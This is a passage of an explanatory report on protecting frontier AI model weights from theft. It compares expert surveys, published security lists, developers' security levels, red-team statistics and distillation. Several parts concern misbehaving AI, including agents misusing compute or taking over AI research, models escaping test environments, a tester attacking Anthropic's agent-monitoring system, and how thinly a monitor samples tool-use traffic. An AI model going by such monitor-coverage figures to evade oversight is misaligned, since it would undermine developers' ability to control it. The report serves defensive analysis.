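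The tables in the paper use shades of pink to show how much the experts disagreed, which deserves as much attention as the ranks. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which ranked fourth, than about the deterrence strategy, which ranked first. On the original scale, the standard deviation was 0.52 for confidential computing, close to the lowest of any project, and 1.12 for the deterrence strategy.

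### Three other ways of asking

RAND relied mainly on interviews for its 2024 report on model weights. Of the 32 people it consulted, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats. RAND asked them to comment on its draft attack scores and encouraged them to focus on those they thought were wrong. This makes good use of busy people's time, but an unchallenged score could mean either that everyone agreed with it or that nobody looked at it closely.

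RAND assigned measures to its five security levels through repeated consultation, without a formula. This avoided a weakness of Gekker and colleagues' lists, where a single vote could change the order. But outsiders can't recalculate RAND's result, so they have to trust how it settled disagreements.

A workshop can also look for statements that everyone accepts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day meeting that the Safe AI Forum organised for 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries. The paper's authors include researchers at Chinese universities and laboratories. The participants discussed the danger that AI agents might take over AI research, and reached "general agreement" on two thresholds and four recommendations.

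A developer crosses the first threshold when giving up its agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

1. thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and how it knows they are safe, even if agents do much of this work;
2. be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

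The second threshold comes when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a leading model. By then, the developer should:

3. rapidly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from this research;
4. have security strong enough to stop insiders, well-funded attackers and AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software.

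Agreement on a minimum is useful when the participants come from rival countries, because each can tell people at home that the others accept it. But it doesn't show which recommendation matters most, and the published list would leave out a measure that half the participants thought was vital and the rest opposed. The fourth recommendation sets a goal without choosing the measures to reach it. Clymer and colleagues refer readers to RAND's 2024 report for those, so their workshop supports strong security but adds no separate evidence for RAND's particular measures. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

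A survey can reach more people than a workshop. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and got 76 complete responses. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk to society, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They could also mark a measure as "not feasible" if the science or technology was not mature enough.

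At least 91% of the experts considered each measure feasible. Checking customers' identities had the most doubters, at 9%. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the strongest support, and 70–91% of the experts thought it would be effective, depending on the risk.

These figures are limited evidence about how the measures would work in practice. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people are most likely to know what goes wrong. The survey also treated "advanced information security" as a single measure, covering everything from protection against hackers to safeguards against insiders. It can suggest how experts rank security against other measures, such as outside audits, but it can't help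 a developer choose between login keys and egress limits.

The way a survey groups measures can also change how effective they appear. In a trial survey, 15 conference attendees rated two-party authorisation, which requires two people to approve critical decisions, among the five least effective of 37 measures. One attendee objected that two badly vetted people could get around it. In the main survey, Uuk and colleagues made it part of a broader measure that also covered risk committees and internal audits, and 59–79% of experts thought that measure would be effective. Neither result shows how well two-party authorisation protects weights, because both surveys were about AI's risks to society.

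### Who takes part, and what they sell

A workshop's recommendations can depend on who takes part. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about protecting algorithmic insights, some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against states. Each group may be right about the attackers it knows, but a panel with more people from one background would probably have rated these measures differently, even with the same evidence.

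The panels also share members. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report, answered Uuk and colleagues' survey and is a senior author of both the 2026 agenda and the report on algorithmic insights. RAND also thanked three of the agenda's other authors, Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, for their expert help in 2024. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and these people are well qualified. But when two panels recommend the same measure, their agreement may partly reflect the opinions of the same people.

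Some of the agenda's authors could also profit from its advice. Two of them co-founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. The company's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The agenda recommends specifications for red-teaming, methods for audits, more security standards and more public investment. According to its disclosure statement, all of these match Irregular's services and could expand the market for them.

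The paper's main safeguard is RAND's peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in any organisation that the recommendations could affect, and they received the full disclosure statement. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is a serious answer, and the treatment of audits is also evidence against bias. A company that wanted to promote its audits probably wouldn't have left them off the list after they ranked second. But reviewers can't know how a panel chosen by people without these interests would have voted.

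The count of existing efforts is a weaker point because it leaves room for judgement and can have a large effect. Red-teaming specifications had a modest importance score of 18 but came second on the published list because the estimated effort was low and few others seemed to be working on them. If the researchers had counted no existing efforts but missed one, the correct score would be half as high, and the project would fall to fifth. Companies often keep such work private. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say the count influenced the overall ranking less than importance or effort did.

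### What a better method would add

The easiest improvement would be to publish the anonymous ratings and test how stable the ranking is. Researchers could recalculate it with a less steep scale, and then with each participant left out in turn. Readers could trust projects more if they stayed near the top each time.

A larger panel would reduce the effect of any one person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, partly through a public form where people with enough relevant experience could nominate themselves. The study covered AI risks in general, but a study of security measures could recruit in the same way. If 272 people had rated the guidance hub, changing one rating from 5 to 4 would have lowered its average by about 0.3 points, compared with 7.5 in the actual workshop. The study also described each level of harm in detail,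 so that the same rating meant roughly the same thing to everyone. However, a larger panel may have a smaller share of people with first-hand experience of state attacks, and it can't correct a mistake that the whole field makes.

Organisers can also ask more concrete questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a benchmark of hacking tasks ranked by difficulty. At a workshop, experts had to assume that an AI model could solve a particular task and every easier one. This described the attacker much more clearly than a phrase like "highly capable AI" would have, though real models sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. A panel on weight security could be just as specific about the attacker, the developer's existing defences and the measure it is judging.

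Another RAND study combined interviews with case studies of seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. These industries have had years to learn which rules companies follow and which they satisfy only on paper. Their experience is more useful for questions about inspections and staff vetting than for technical ones about AI chips.

Expert workshops don't replace measurement, and Uuk and colleagues called for data on what measures cost and how they change the rate of incidents. Thefts of weights are too rare to provide such data, but developers could hide a decoy weights file in a realistic copy of their systems, hire several red teams, and record how long each takes to reach the file with and without a given security measure. Such tests could produce results within months, and developers could share the results without revealing where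 their real weights are.

Hired teams can't imitate a state that spends years and $1 billion on one operation, so defences against the strongest attackers will still have to rely on expert judgement. If experts predicted the results of the teams' tests beforehand, researchers could see whose predictions were accurate and give those people's opinions more weight on questions that can't be tested.

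## Where do the published lists of measures agree and differ?

Security teams can draw on at least six published lists of measures for protecting frontier models. Google DeepMind's account of its approach, the agenda from RAND and Irregular, and the draft SL5 standard date from 2025 and 2026. A government, a research organisation and an industry body published shorter lists in 2023 and 2024.

### The earlier lists

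The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) appeared in October 2023, shortly before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and wrote this document partly to help readers judge them. It covers nine areas of AI safety. In the area of security, it lists eight practices for a developer:

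- protect the whole AI system, including its infrastructure and suppliers;
- know which assets it holds, such as weights and training data, and protect them;
- keep staff and leaders informed about new threats;
- plan for incidents that involve AI;
- watch systems for changes in behaviour that could indicate an attack;
- help customers use its products securely;
- manage physical, personnel and cyber risks together;
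- reduce the risk from insiders.

The government called the document a "potential menu" and did not recommend any particular combination of practices. Developers were already using some of them, while others were only under discussion. The government warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable, and it expected to update the document regularly. The government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, from January 2025, covers AI systems in general and is not a new edition of the document.

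RAND wrote its 2024 report for security teams at frontier developers and for the policymakers who deal with them. It named eight urgent priorities:

1. write a security plan, based on a full threat model, for preventing theft of the weights;
2. move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems with restricted access;
3. cut the number of people who may access the weights;
4. harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model;
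5. set up an insider threat programme;
6. build several layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights;
7. hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the likely attackers;
8. use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs.

RAND also gave three examples of work that developers should begin soon because it could take years: physical limits on outgoing data, a hardware module that holds the weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

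RAND chose the eight priorities because they were critical, mostly achievable within about a year, and not yet fully in place at frontier developers. A measure may therefore be missing from the list because developers had already adopted it, which may be why hardware login keys aren't there. The priorities also come from different security levels. Centralising copies belongs to SL2 and the insider programme to SL3, while confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND's only revision, in June 2024, made small corrections and additions. The 2026 follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the framework to algorithmic insights and does not replace the list.

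The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published the companies' own list in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. The Forum drew on its members' publications and on discussions with their security experts to set out a baseline of how companies approach security. The brief refers to NIST guidance that first appeared in 2024, so it dates from that year or later. The Forum described it as the first in a series, with more detailed briefs to follow.

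Most of the brief is established security practice. It recommends giving people and software only the access they need, requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, and dividing duties among teams. It also recommends "zero trust", which means checking every user and device, even those already inside the company's network. Other parts cover encryption, testing, insider threats, incident response and existing standards.

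### The lists side by side

In the table, "now" means that a list presents the measure as something a developer can do with existing means. "Later" means that the measure first needs construction, development or outside help, and "absent" means that it isn't among the list's recommendations. The RAND column covers only RAND's priorities and longer-term examples, and the agenda column covers the 18 projects that Gekker and colleagues selected.

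| Measure | RAND priorities | UK list | Forum brief | DeepMind account | AI Security Priorities | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Now | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Later |
| Fewer people | Now | Absent | Now | Now | Absent | Later |
| Two-party authorisation | Absent | Absent | Now | Now (as a goal) | Absent | Later |
| Insider programme | Now | Now | Now | Now (access checks) | Later | Later |
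| Egress limits | Later | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Later |
| Confidential computing | Now | Absent | Absent | Now | Later | Later |
| Supply-chain checks | Absent | Now | Now | Absent | Absent | Later |
| Outside red-teaming | Now | Now (models) | Now (any team) | Now (any team) | Later | Absent |
| Incident sharing | Absent | Now | Absent | Absent | Later | Absent |
| Physical security | Absent | Now | Absent | Now (building access) | Later | Later |
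| Isolated networks | Later | Absent | Absent | Absent | Later | Later |
| Agent permissions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Now | Later | Later |

Some cells in the table required judgement. The table counts two-party authorisation as a goal for DeepMind because DeepMind aims to limit how many people can reach the weights alone, which is the purpose of that measure. Shah and colleagues also consider confidential computing easier to use for running a finished model than for training one, because training in enclaves requires bigger changes to infrastructure and makes debugging harder.

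### What most of the lists include

Protection against insiders is the only measure in every column. Red-teaming is in five. The SL5 draft omits it because the draft covers only work with long lead times, though one of its NIST controls requires regular tests of whether data can be smuggled out. Four lists recommend limiting the number of people with access, and four recommend confidential computing.

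Some measures have wider support than the table suggests. RAND did not list two-party authorisation, supplier checks or physical security among its priorities, but it included all three in its security levels.

The six lists share contributors, as the expert panels do, so they are not independent opinions. For example, RAND's 2024 report, the agenda and the SL5 draft all thank Phil Venables, formerly security chief of Google Cloud. The lists' agreement on a measure is good evidence that experienced people find it sensible, but weaker evidence that it works.

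Lists can also use the same name for very different amounts of work, so a company could truthfully say that it checks its supply chain after doing much less than some lists propose. The UK government suggests that developers regularly assess their suppliers and hold them to the developer's own standards. The Frontier Model Forum mainly points to an existing framework for software. The SL5 draft would also have developers inspect critical hardware, for instance with X-rays, test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and extend their security requirements to their suppliers' subcontractors.

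The lists differ as much on red-teaming. The UK list mostly concerns attacks on the model, such as attempts to copy it through its answers. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as a dishonest employee. Shah and colleagues don't require outsiders, but they would give the testers extra advantages, such as knowing every protection in advance or facing deliberately weakened ones, because a real attacker may put in more effort. The testers would identify the assumptions behind the developer's written argument that its protections are adequate, then look for cases where those assumptions fail.

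Insider programmes range from good management to something close to a security clearance. The UK list makes the company's board responsible for protective security and covers permanent, temporary and contract workers. The Forum adds software to detect unusual behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat background checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. They would also require people in the middle of their five-level scale to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.

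### What only the stricter lists include

Only RAND and the SL5 draft include limits on outgoing data (egress limits), and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a limit suits an internal research cluster much better than a popular public service.

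The "later" in RAND's column refers to physical limits. Developers can set limits in software much sooner, as Anthropic has done.

Isolated networks appear in these two lists and in the agenda, where Gekker and colleagues discuss them as part of public-private partnerships. They argue that a private company cannot build facilities secure enough for SL5 without the government's help. Among measures for the top two security levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would seriously harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture, as an isolated network would.

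Only RAND and the SL5 draft recommend having fewer copies of the weights, which is more surprising because the measure is cheap. The broader lists may leave it out because it is too specific for advice that covers many kinds of data. The UK list comes close, since it recommends tracking every asset and being able to return to a known safe version.

The Forum also recommends reliable backups, which means keeping more copies. A developer can reconcile this with RAND's advice by keeping one or two encrypted backups under the same access rules as the original and deleting the rest. If the infrastructure team follows the Forum's advice and the security team follows RAND's without coordinating, the backup may be much less secure than the original.

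Incident sharing is also in only two lists, although it had some of the strongest support in Uuk and colleagues' survey. The UK government suggests that companies report near misses as well as breaches, and say which models were involved and how they could have prevented the incident. Companies may have left incident sharing out of their own baseline because reporting an incident mostly benefits others and embarrasses the company that reports it.

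### What the lists leave out

Reducing the number of people with access to weights and limiting egress (outbound data) are the two measures that most need a numerical target, but none of the lists gives one. RAND recommends reducing access but names no figure because its experts could not agree. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces could make the disagreement matter less. Thiergart and colleagues list the exact egress cap as an open question.

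The three earlier lists also provide little help after a theft. The Forum's recovery advice covers only restoring a model that someone has damaged or deleted. RAND called planning for a stolen model important but left it out of its study. The agenda proposes playbooks for AI security incidents in general, and a developer could write one for stolen weights now. The playbook would need to specify who informs the government, which keys to replace first, and how to warn people the stolen model could harm.

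No list has a separate heading for the test environments from which models reached real companies in 2026. The agenda comes closest, with a project on how AI systems could attack the infrastructure they run on. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft would confine experiments run by AI models, but it leaves most measures specific to misbehaving AI for a later version.

### Why the lists differ

Some gaps in the lists are due to their age. The lists from 2023 and 2024 do not specifically cover permissions for AI agents, but all three later lists do. DeepMind's account, by Shah and colleagues, includes these permissions in its defence against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It proposes applying ordinary computer security to the model itself in case its training has failed. A developer that based its plan on the 2024 lists alone would miss the weaknesses behind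 several of the worst incidents of 2026.

The lists' purposes explain more of their differences. The Forum wanted a baseline that all its members could accept, so its brief contains little that would disrupt a company. RAND was looking for important gaps, so it skipped much of what companies already did. The SL5 Task Force designs defences against the most capable states and includes only what has to start early. Gekker and colleagues wrote an agenda for people deciding which projects to work on or pay for, so their column has no "now" entries.

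The lists also use different standards for what is feasible. The Forum lists practices that companies already use. Companies could carry out RAND's priorities within a year if management put them first, though this may be expensive. For SL5, RAND left out measures that required new research or that nobody knew to be possible, but many of those it kept still needed years of development. A completely isolated network is feasible by RAND's standard for SL5 but not by the Forum's, because a company could not sell access to a model kept only there.

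These standards affect the dates that the lists give. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. Their agenda came out in July 2026, so that means 2031 at the earliest, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force's target. The later date looks more realistic for a company that has not yet chosen a site or talked to chip makers.

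### An order of work

The order below is based on where the lists overlap and on the lessons of the 2026 incidents. No government, company or research group has issued it as an official list.

1. **Find the weights and everyone who can reach them.** The search should cover backups, suppliers, automated accounts and AI agents. The developer then deletes copies nobody needs and moves the rest to a few monitored systems.
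2. **Cut access.** Each person, program and agent keeps only the access its work requires. Staff log in with hardware keys, and a second person approves any direct access to the weights.
3. **Close off the test environments.** Before testing a model's hacking ability, staff check for both direct and indirect routes to the internet.
4. **Prepare for insiders, suppliers and incidents.** The developer sets up an insider programme, tests its suppliers' access, and practises its response to a theft of the weights, including whom it would tell.
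5. **Hire an outside red team.** The team tries to reach the weights, with inside knowledge and an ordinary employee's account. The developer fixes what it finds and repeats the exercise.
6. **Protect the weights in use and on the way out.** The developer moves finished models into confidential computing where its chips support this, measures outgoing traffic, and then sets a cap.

If a developer hired the red team first, the team would probably spend its first expensive weeks finding forgotten copies and old accounts that the company's own staff could have found. The choice would still be reasonable, since an attack would show which gaps matter most.

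The contents of this list deserve more confidence than the order, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which mattered most. They overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run security infrastructure, which lets a team see what is happening on its systems and apply new rules everywhere at once. Without it, every step will be slower. Many developers may already have much of it, since RAND thought in its 2026 work on algorithmic insights that most frontier developers might already be following industry practices close to its lower levels.

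Work with long lead times has to run alongside these steps. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, because the cost rises steeply, but it says a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures in parallel. A developer that wants the option of SL5 by 2029 is in that position, so it should appoint someone to deal with sites, chip makers and staff vetting in the same month that it starts searching for stray copies of its weights.

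## How secure are the leading developers, and is partial protection worth having?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND level that should stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. Its sources were two people who knew the results of security reviews of the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story and adds that Reuters could not independently verify it.

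Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' security spending did not match what they say about the risks.

Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to the company's internal systems. An outsider can read a company's policies, talk to former staff and probe its public servers, but can't count the accounts that can read the weights or see whether approvers read the requests they approve. Reviewers might therefore underrate a company's security by giving no credit for a control they can't see, or overrate it by assuming that staff follow a written rule when they don't.

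Even so, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes the rating plausible. According to ai.rud.is, the report says that the company's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of new zero-days. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as gangs, so a company that met ASL-3 and did nothing more would probably fall just below SL3. Anthropic's actual defences may be better than its stated aim, and this reasoning does not apply to OpenAI.

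The August report adds that no frontier developer can stop the attackers outside the report's scope. Other developers have published less about their own security levels. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security from SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. These recommendations were for the whole field, and the framework did not state which level Google had reached. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information, but it published little that outsiders could use to check this claim.

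Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the 2026 version of the company's safety policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants all developers to be required to do. The recommendations for the industry include SL4.

The leading developers are also hiring people who know how states attack. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, said states now target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries.

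### Has Anthropic met its own standard?

People have argued since 2025 about whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard it set itself. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard, so that it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3.

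The change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, removed a large group of potential thieves from the standard, because the company defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. An if-then commitment, in which a company promises stronger safeguards once its models become more capable, is worth less if the company can relax those safeguards just before they take effect.

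The French non-profit SaferAI graded developers' risk management in July 2025. According to Time, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic's score fell from the previous round, partly because it had weakened its commitment on insiders. SaferAI grades what companies have published and promised, so a company with strong defences but a vague policy would score badly. Google DeepMind's low score is therefore weak evidence about how hard its weights are to steal.

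Critics have also asked whether someone at one of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models could use physical access to the machines to take the weights. ASL-3 is supposed to protect the weights from corporate spies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models of their own. Anthropic's policy requires it to document how models in a partner's data centre meet the standard. On one reading, the policy also treats the partner's staff as outsiders, so the exclusion for insiders wouldn't apply to them.

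An Anthropic employee replied publicly that, as they understood it, the standard covers partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee thought Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

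Cheap attacks on enclaves make this harder to accept, because attacks such as TEE.fail require physical access to servers, which a cloud technician has. The technician would still have to install a circuit board without guards or colleagues noticing. The partners' security might stop a lone technician but not a scheme supported by a partner's own managers. Someone would have to inspect the data centres to find out, and an outsider who did would probably have to keep the details secret.

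### What break-ins, audits and red teams can show

Outsiders broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems the following month.

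These cases suggest that a small team can get through a frontier developer's outer layer of security. A company breached this way could still meet SL3, which requires a second layer behind the first. Neither case appears to have tested the layer around the weights.

In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the break-in to Anthropic's Slack the scariest of these hacks. Both companies do much of their work on Slack, a chat service. He also notes that friendly hackers have been behind most of the important hacks so far. This is partly because friendly hackers publish what they find, while a spy who had read the same chats would have kept quiet.

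A developer's security level is much harder to verify than a single break-in. "Just below SL3" could mean that a company lacks one measure or a dozen. A rating of the main computing cluster may not cover a copy of the weights stored elsewhere, and any rating can go out of date within weeks if the developer starts using a new data centre.

Red-teaming provides more direct evidence, but mostly when the red team wins. A team that reaches the weights has proved that the defences are inadequate, while a team that fails has proved much less. If n independent attempts all have the same chance of success, p, and all of them fail, then at 95% confidence

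highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failed attempts by a red team, the chance that any one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 45%. After 30, it could still be nearly 10%. These results would also apply only to attackers about as strong as the red team, so an intelligence agency might still succeed in a year even if 30 professional teams had each failed after a month.

An auditor with access to internal systems could count the accounts that can read model weights, search for copies missing from the company's list, and check whether a second person approved each of 100 past requests. The auditor could publish the security level reached for each asset, the number of open exceptions and the inspection date without describing any weakness that an attacker could use.

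The value of such a review depends on its terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

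METR's review did not cover weight security. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Practical testing can reveal problems that a document review would miss. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

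The August report also discloses how much internal AI activity this system checks. One monitor samples 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic. If an agent had 50 suspicious exchanges there, a random 0.2% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in this thinly sampled traffic. An outside reviewer can use figures like these much more easily than a statement that the company monitors its agents.

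### If a state can get in anyway

A sceptic might argue that weaker protection is a waste of money if no frontier developer can stop a determined state. On this view, China's intelligence services would take the weights even if a developer had reached SL3, and the security measures would have inconvenienced its researchers without any benefit.

RAND's experts, who could not agree on what SL4 and SL5 require, give this argument some support. If the pessimists are right, a developer could spend billions on isolated networks and shielded buildings and still lose its weights. But the optimists thought even SL3 would be enough, so the disagreement is a reason to doubt any precise claim about what states can do, including the claim that they will always succeed.

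The argument also assumes that states are the only thieves who matter. Suppose that in a given year, with basic security, criminals have a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights and insiders have a 5% chance. Suppose that SL3 measures reduce these chances to 1% and 2% but have no effect on states. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the groups steals the weights is:

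| States' chance of success | With basic security | With SL3 measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 22% |
| 60% | 66% | 61% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the sceptic is partly right. The more likely a state is to succeed, the less SL3 lowers the overall chance of theft. But the overall chance counts all thefts equally, even though some would do more harm than others. A state would probably keep a stolen model secret for its own use, while a gang might sell it to any buyer, including people who want to attack hospitals or build weapons. In the example, SL3 makes theft by criminals ten times less likely whatever states do.

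SL3 measures may also deter states more than the table indicates. If a routine operation is no longer enough to steal the weights, a state has to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target. It may also have to use zero-days it was saving, and if the developer notices the attack, the software makers can fix those flaws everywhere. Some states will decide that a model is worth this, but others may wait or choose a less protected developer.

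Attackers who are weaker than states are also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. All the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards.

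A thief who had the weights could avoid many of those safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, but the two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is. The difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

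### How long a lead lasts

Another objection is that thieves can just wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download, to catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, there is little reason to steal Mythos 5.

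A short lead reduces the value of a theft, but it also makes delaying the thief more useful. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new model after six months. Someone who steals the new model on its first day gains six months, and someone who takes four months to steal it gains two. A developer that can hold out for six months has protected nearly all of the model's value to a thief, even if its defences fail later. If the lead were two years, holding out for six months would protect only a quarter of that value.

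Defenders can use this time too. Before releasing models with Mythos-level hacking ability to the public, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can find and fix flaws in important software. If criminals had stolen the model on the first day, they could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

Comparisons between public models can also understate the lead over open-weight models. Anthropic's August report describes Model 2, an internal-only model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A thief who reached the company's research systems might get a model further ahead of open-weight ones than anything on sale. The objection is therefore weaker for a newly trained model than for one that has been on sale for months.

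### Distillation as a way round

A rival that can't steal the weights can still try distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Egress limits and two-party authorisation have no effect on distillation, because the answers leave through the normal service.

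Distillation can preserve most of a model's ability in a much smaller one. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a 32-billion-weight model that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its own 671-billion-weight model, R1. The smaller model, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5%.

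This was close to an ideal case for distillation, because DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning as well as its answers. An outsider copying a leading American model usually sees less. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. The text that Fable 5 writes between uses of software tools can also reveal how it plans its work, so Anthropic has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, shorten any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens.

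Anthropic tested these defences as a copier would, by training other models on real transcripts. It compared how much the models improved with and without the protection. The company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real gain in an area such as coding, hacking or biology. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In July 2026 the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

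Even someone who successfully copies a model by training another on its answers gets less than someone who steals its weights. The copier needs a good model to start from and the computing power to train it, and that model mostly learns the abilities that the copier's questions brought out. The copier can't study the original's internal calculations or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer also has a chance to notice millions of unusual questions and close the accounts, though closing 24,000 accounts after 16 million exchanges does not undo the copying.

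The August report argues that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because they close easier routes. A developer that makes distillation harder without improving the security of its weights may only lead its rivals to try theft instead. Weak defences against distillation are therefore a poor reason to neglect weight security, because a developer will need it more once those defences improve.

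### What protection costs

The measures needed for better security could delay new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require developers to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access.

A rough calculation shows when security is worth the delay it causes. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival, and strict security slows its research by 10%, or 1.2 months over a year. If the rival stole its best model, the developer could lose its whole six-month lead. Counting only this lead, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). Measures that slow research by 1% need to reduce that chance by only two points.

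Login keys, fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access are easy to justify by this test, because they hardly slow anyone down once in place. An isolated network would need to bring a much larger benefit, and the developer would have to believe that it works against states. The test leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to other people, and counting that harm would justify spending more in both cases.

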